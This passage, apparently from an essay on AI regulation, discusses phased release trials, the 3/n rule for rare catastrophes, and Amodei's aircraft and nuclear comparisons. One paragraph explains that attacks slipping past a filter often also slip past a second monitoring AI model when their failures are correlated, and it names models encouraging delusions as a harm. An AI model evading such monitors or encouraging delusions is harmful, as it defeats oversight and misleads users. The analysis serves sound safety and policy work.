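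Phased trials would suit some AI risks. A developer could release a model to 1,000 people, then 100,000, then everyone, and look for common harms such as encouraging delusions. Trials would work poorly for rare catastrophes, because they would reveal the danger only after a disaster had happened, and they would take too long. Suppose a million people will use a model, and the regulator wants less than a 1% chance that any of them causes a disaster with it in a year. The yearly risk per user then has to be below one in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 300 million user-years without a disaster, or 300 years of use by all million people.

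Aircraft engineers avoid such trials by adding up the failure rates of parts, but AI developers can't yet do the same. If a filter and a second AI model that monitors the first each miss one attack in 1,000, together they will miss only one in a million if their failures are independent. But an attack that gets past one may well get past the other, especially if developers trained both on similar data, and then the combined rate could be close to one in 1,000.

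Amodei treats the comparison with aircraft as temporary. If AI models come to threaten humanity as a whole, he writes, governments may have to treat them less like aeroplanes and more like material for nuclear weapons. In the same essay, he asks the FDA to approve drugs faster, partly by accepting computer simulations in place of some trials, because he expects AI to produce many more good drugs.
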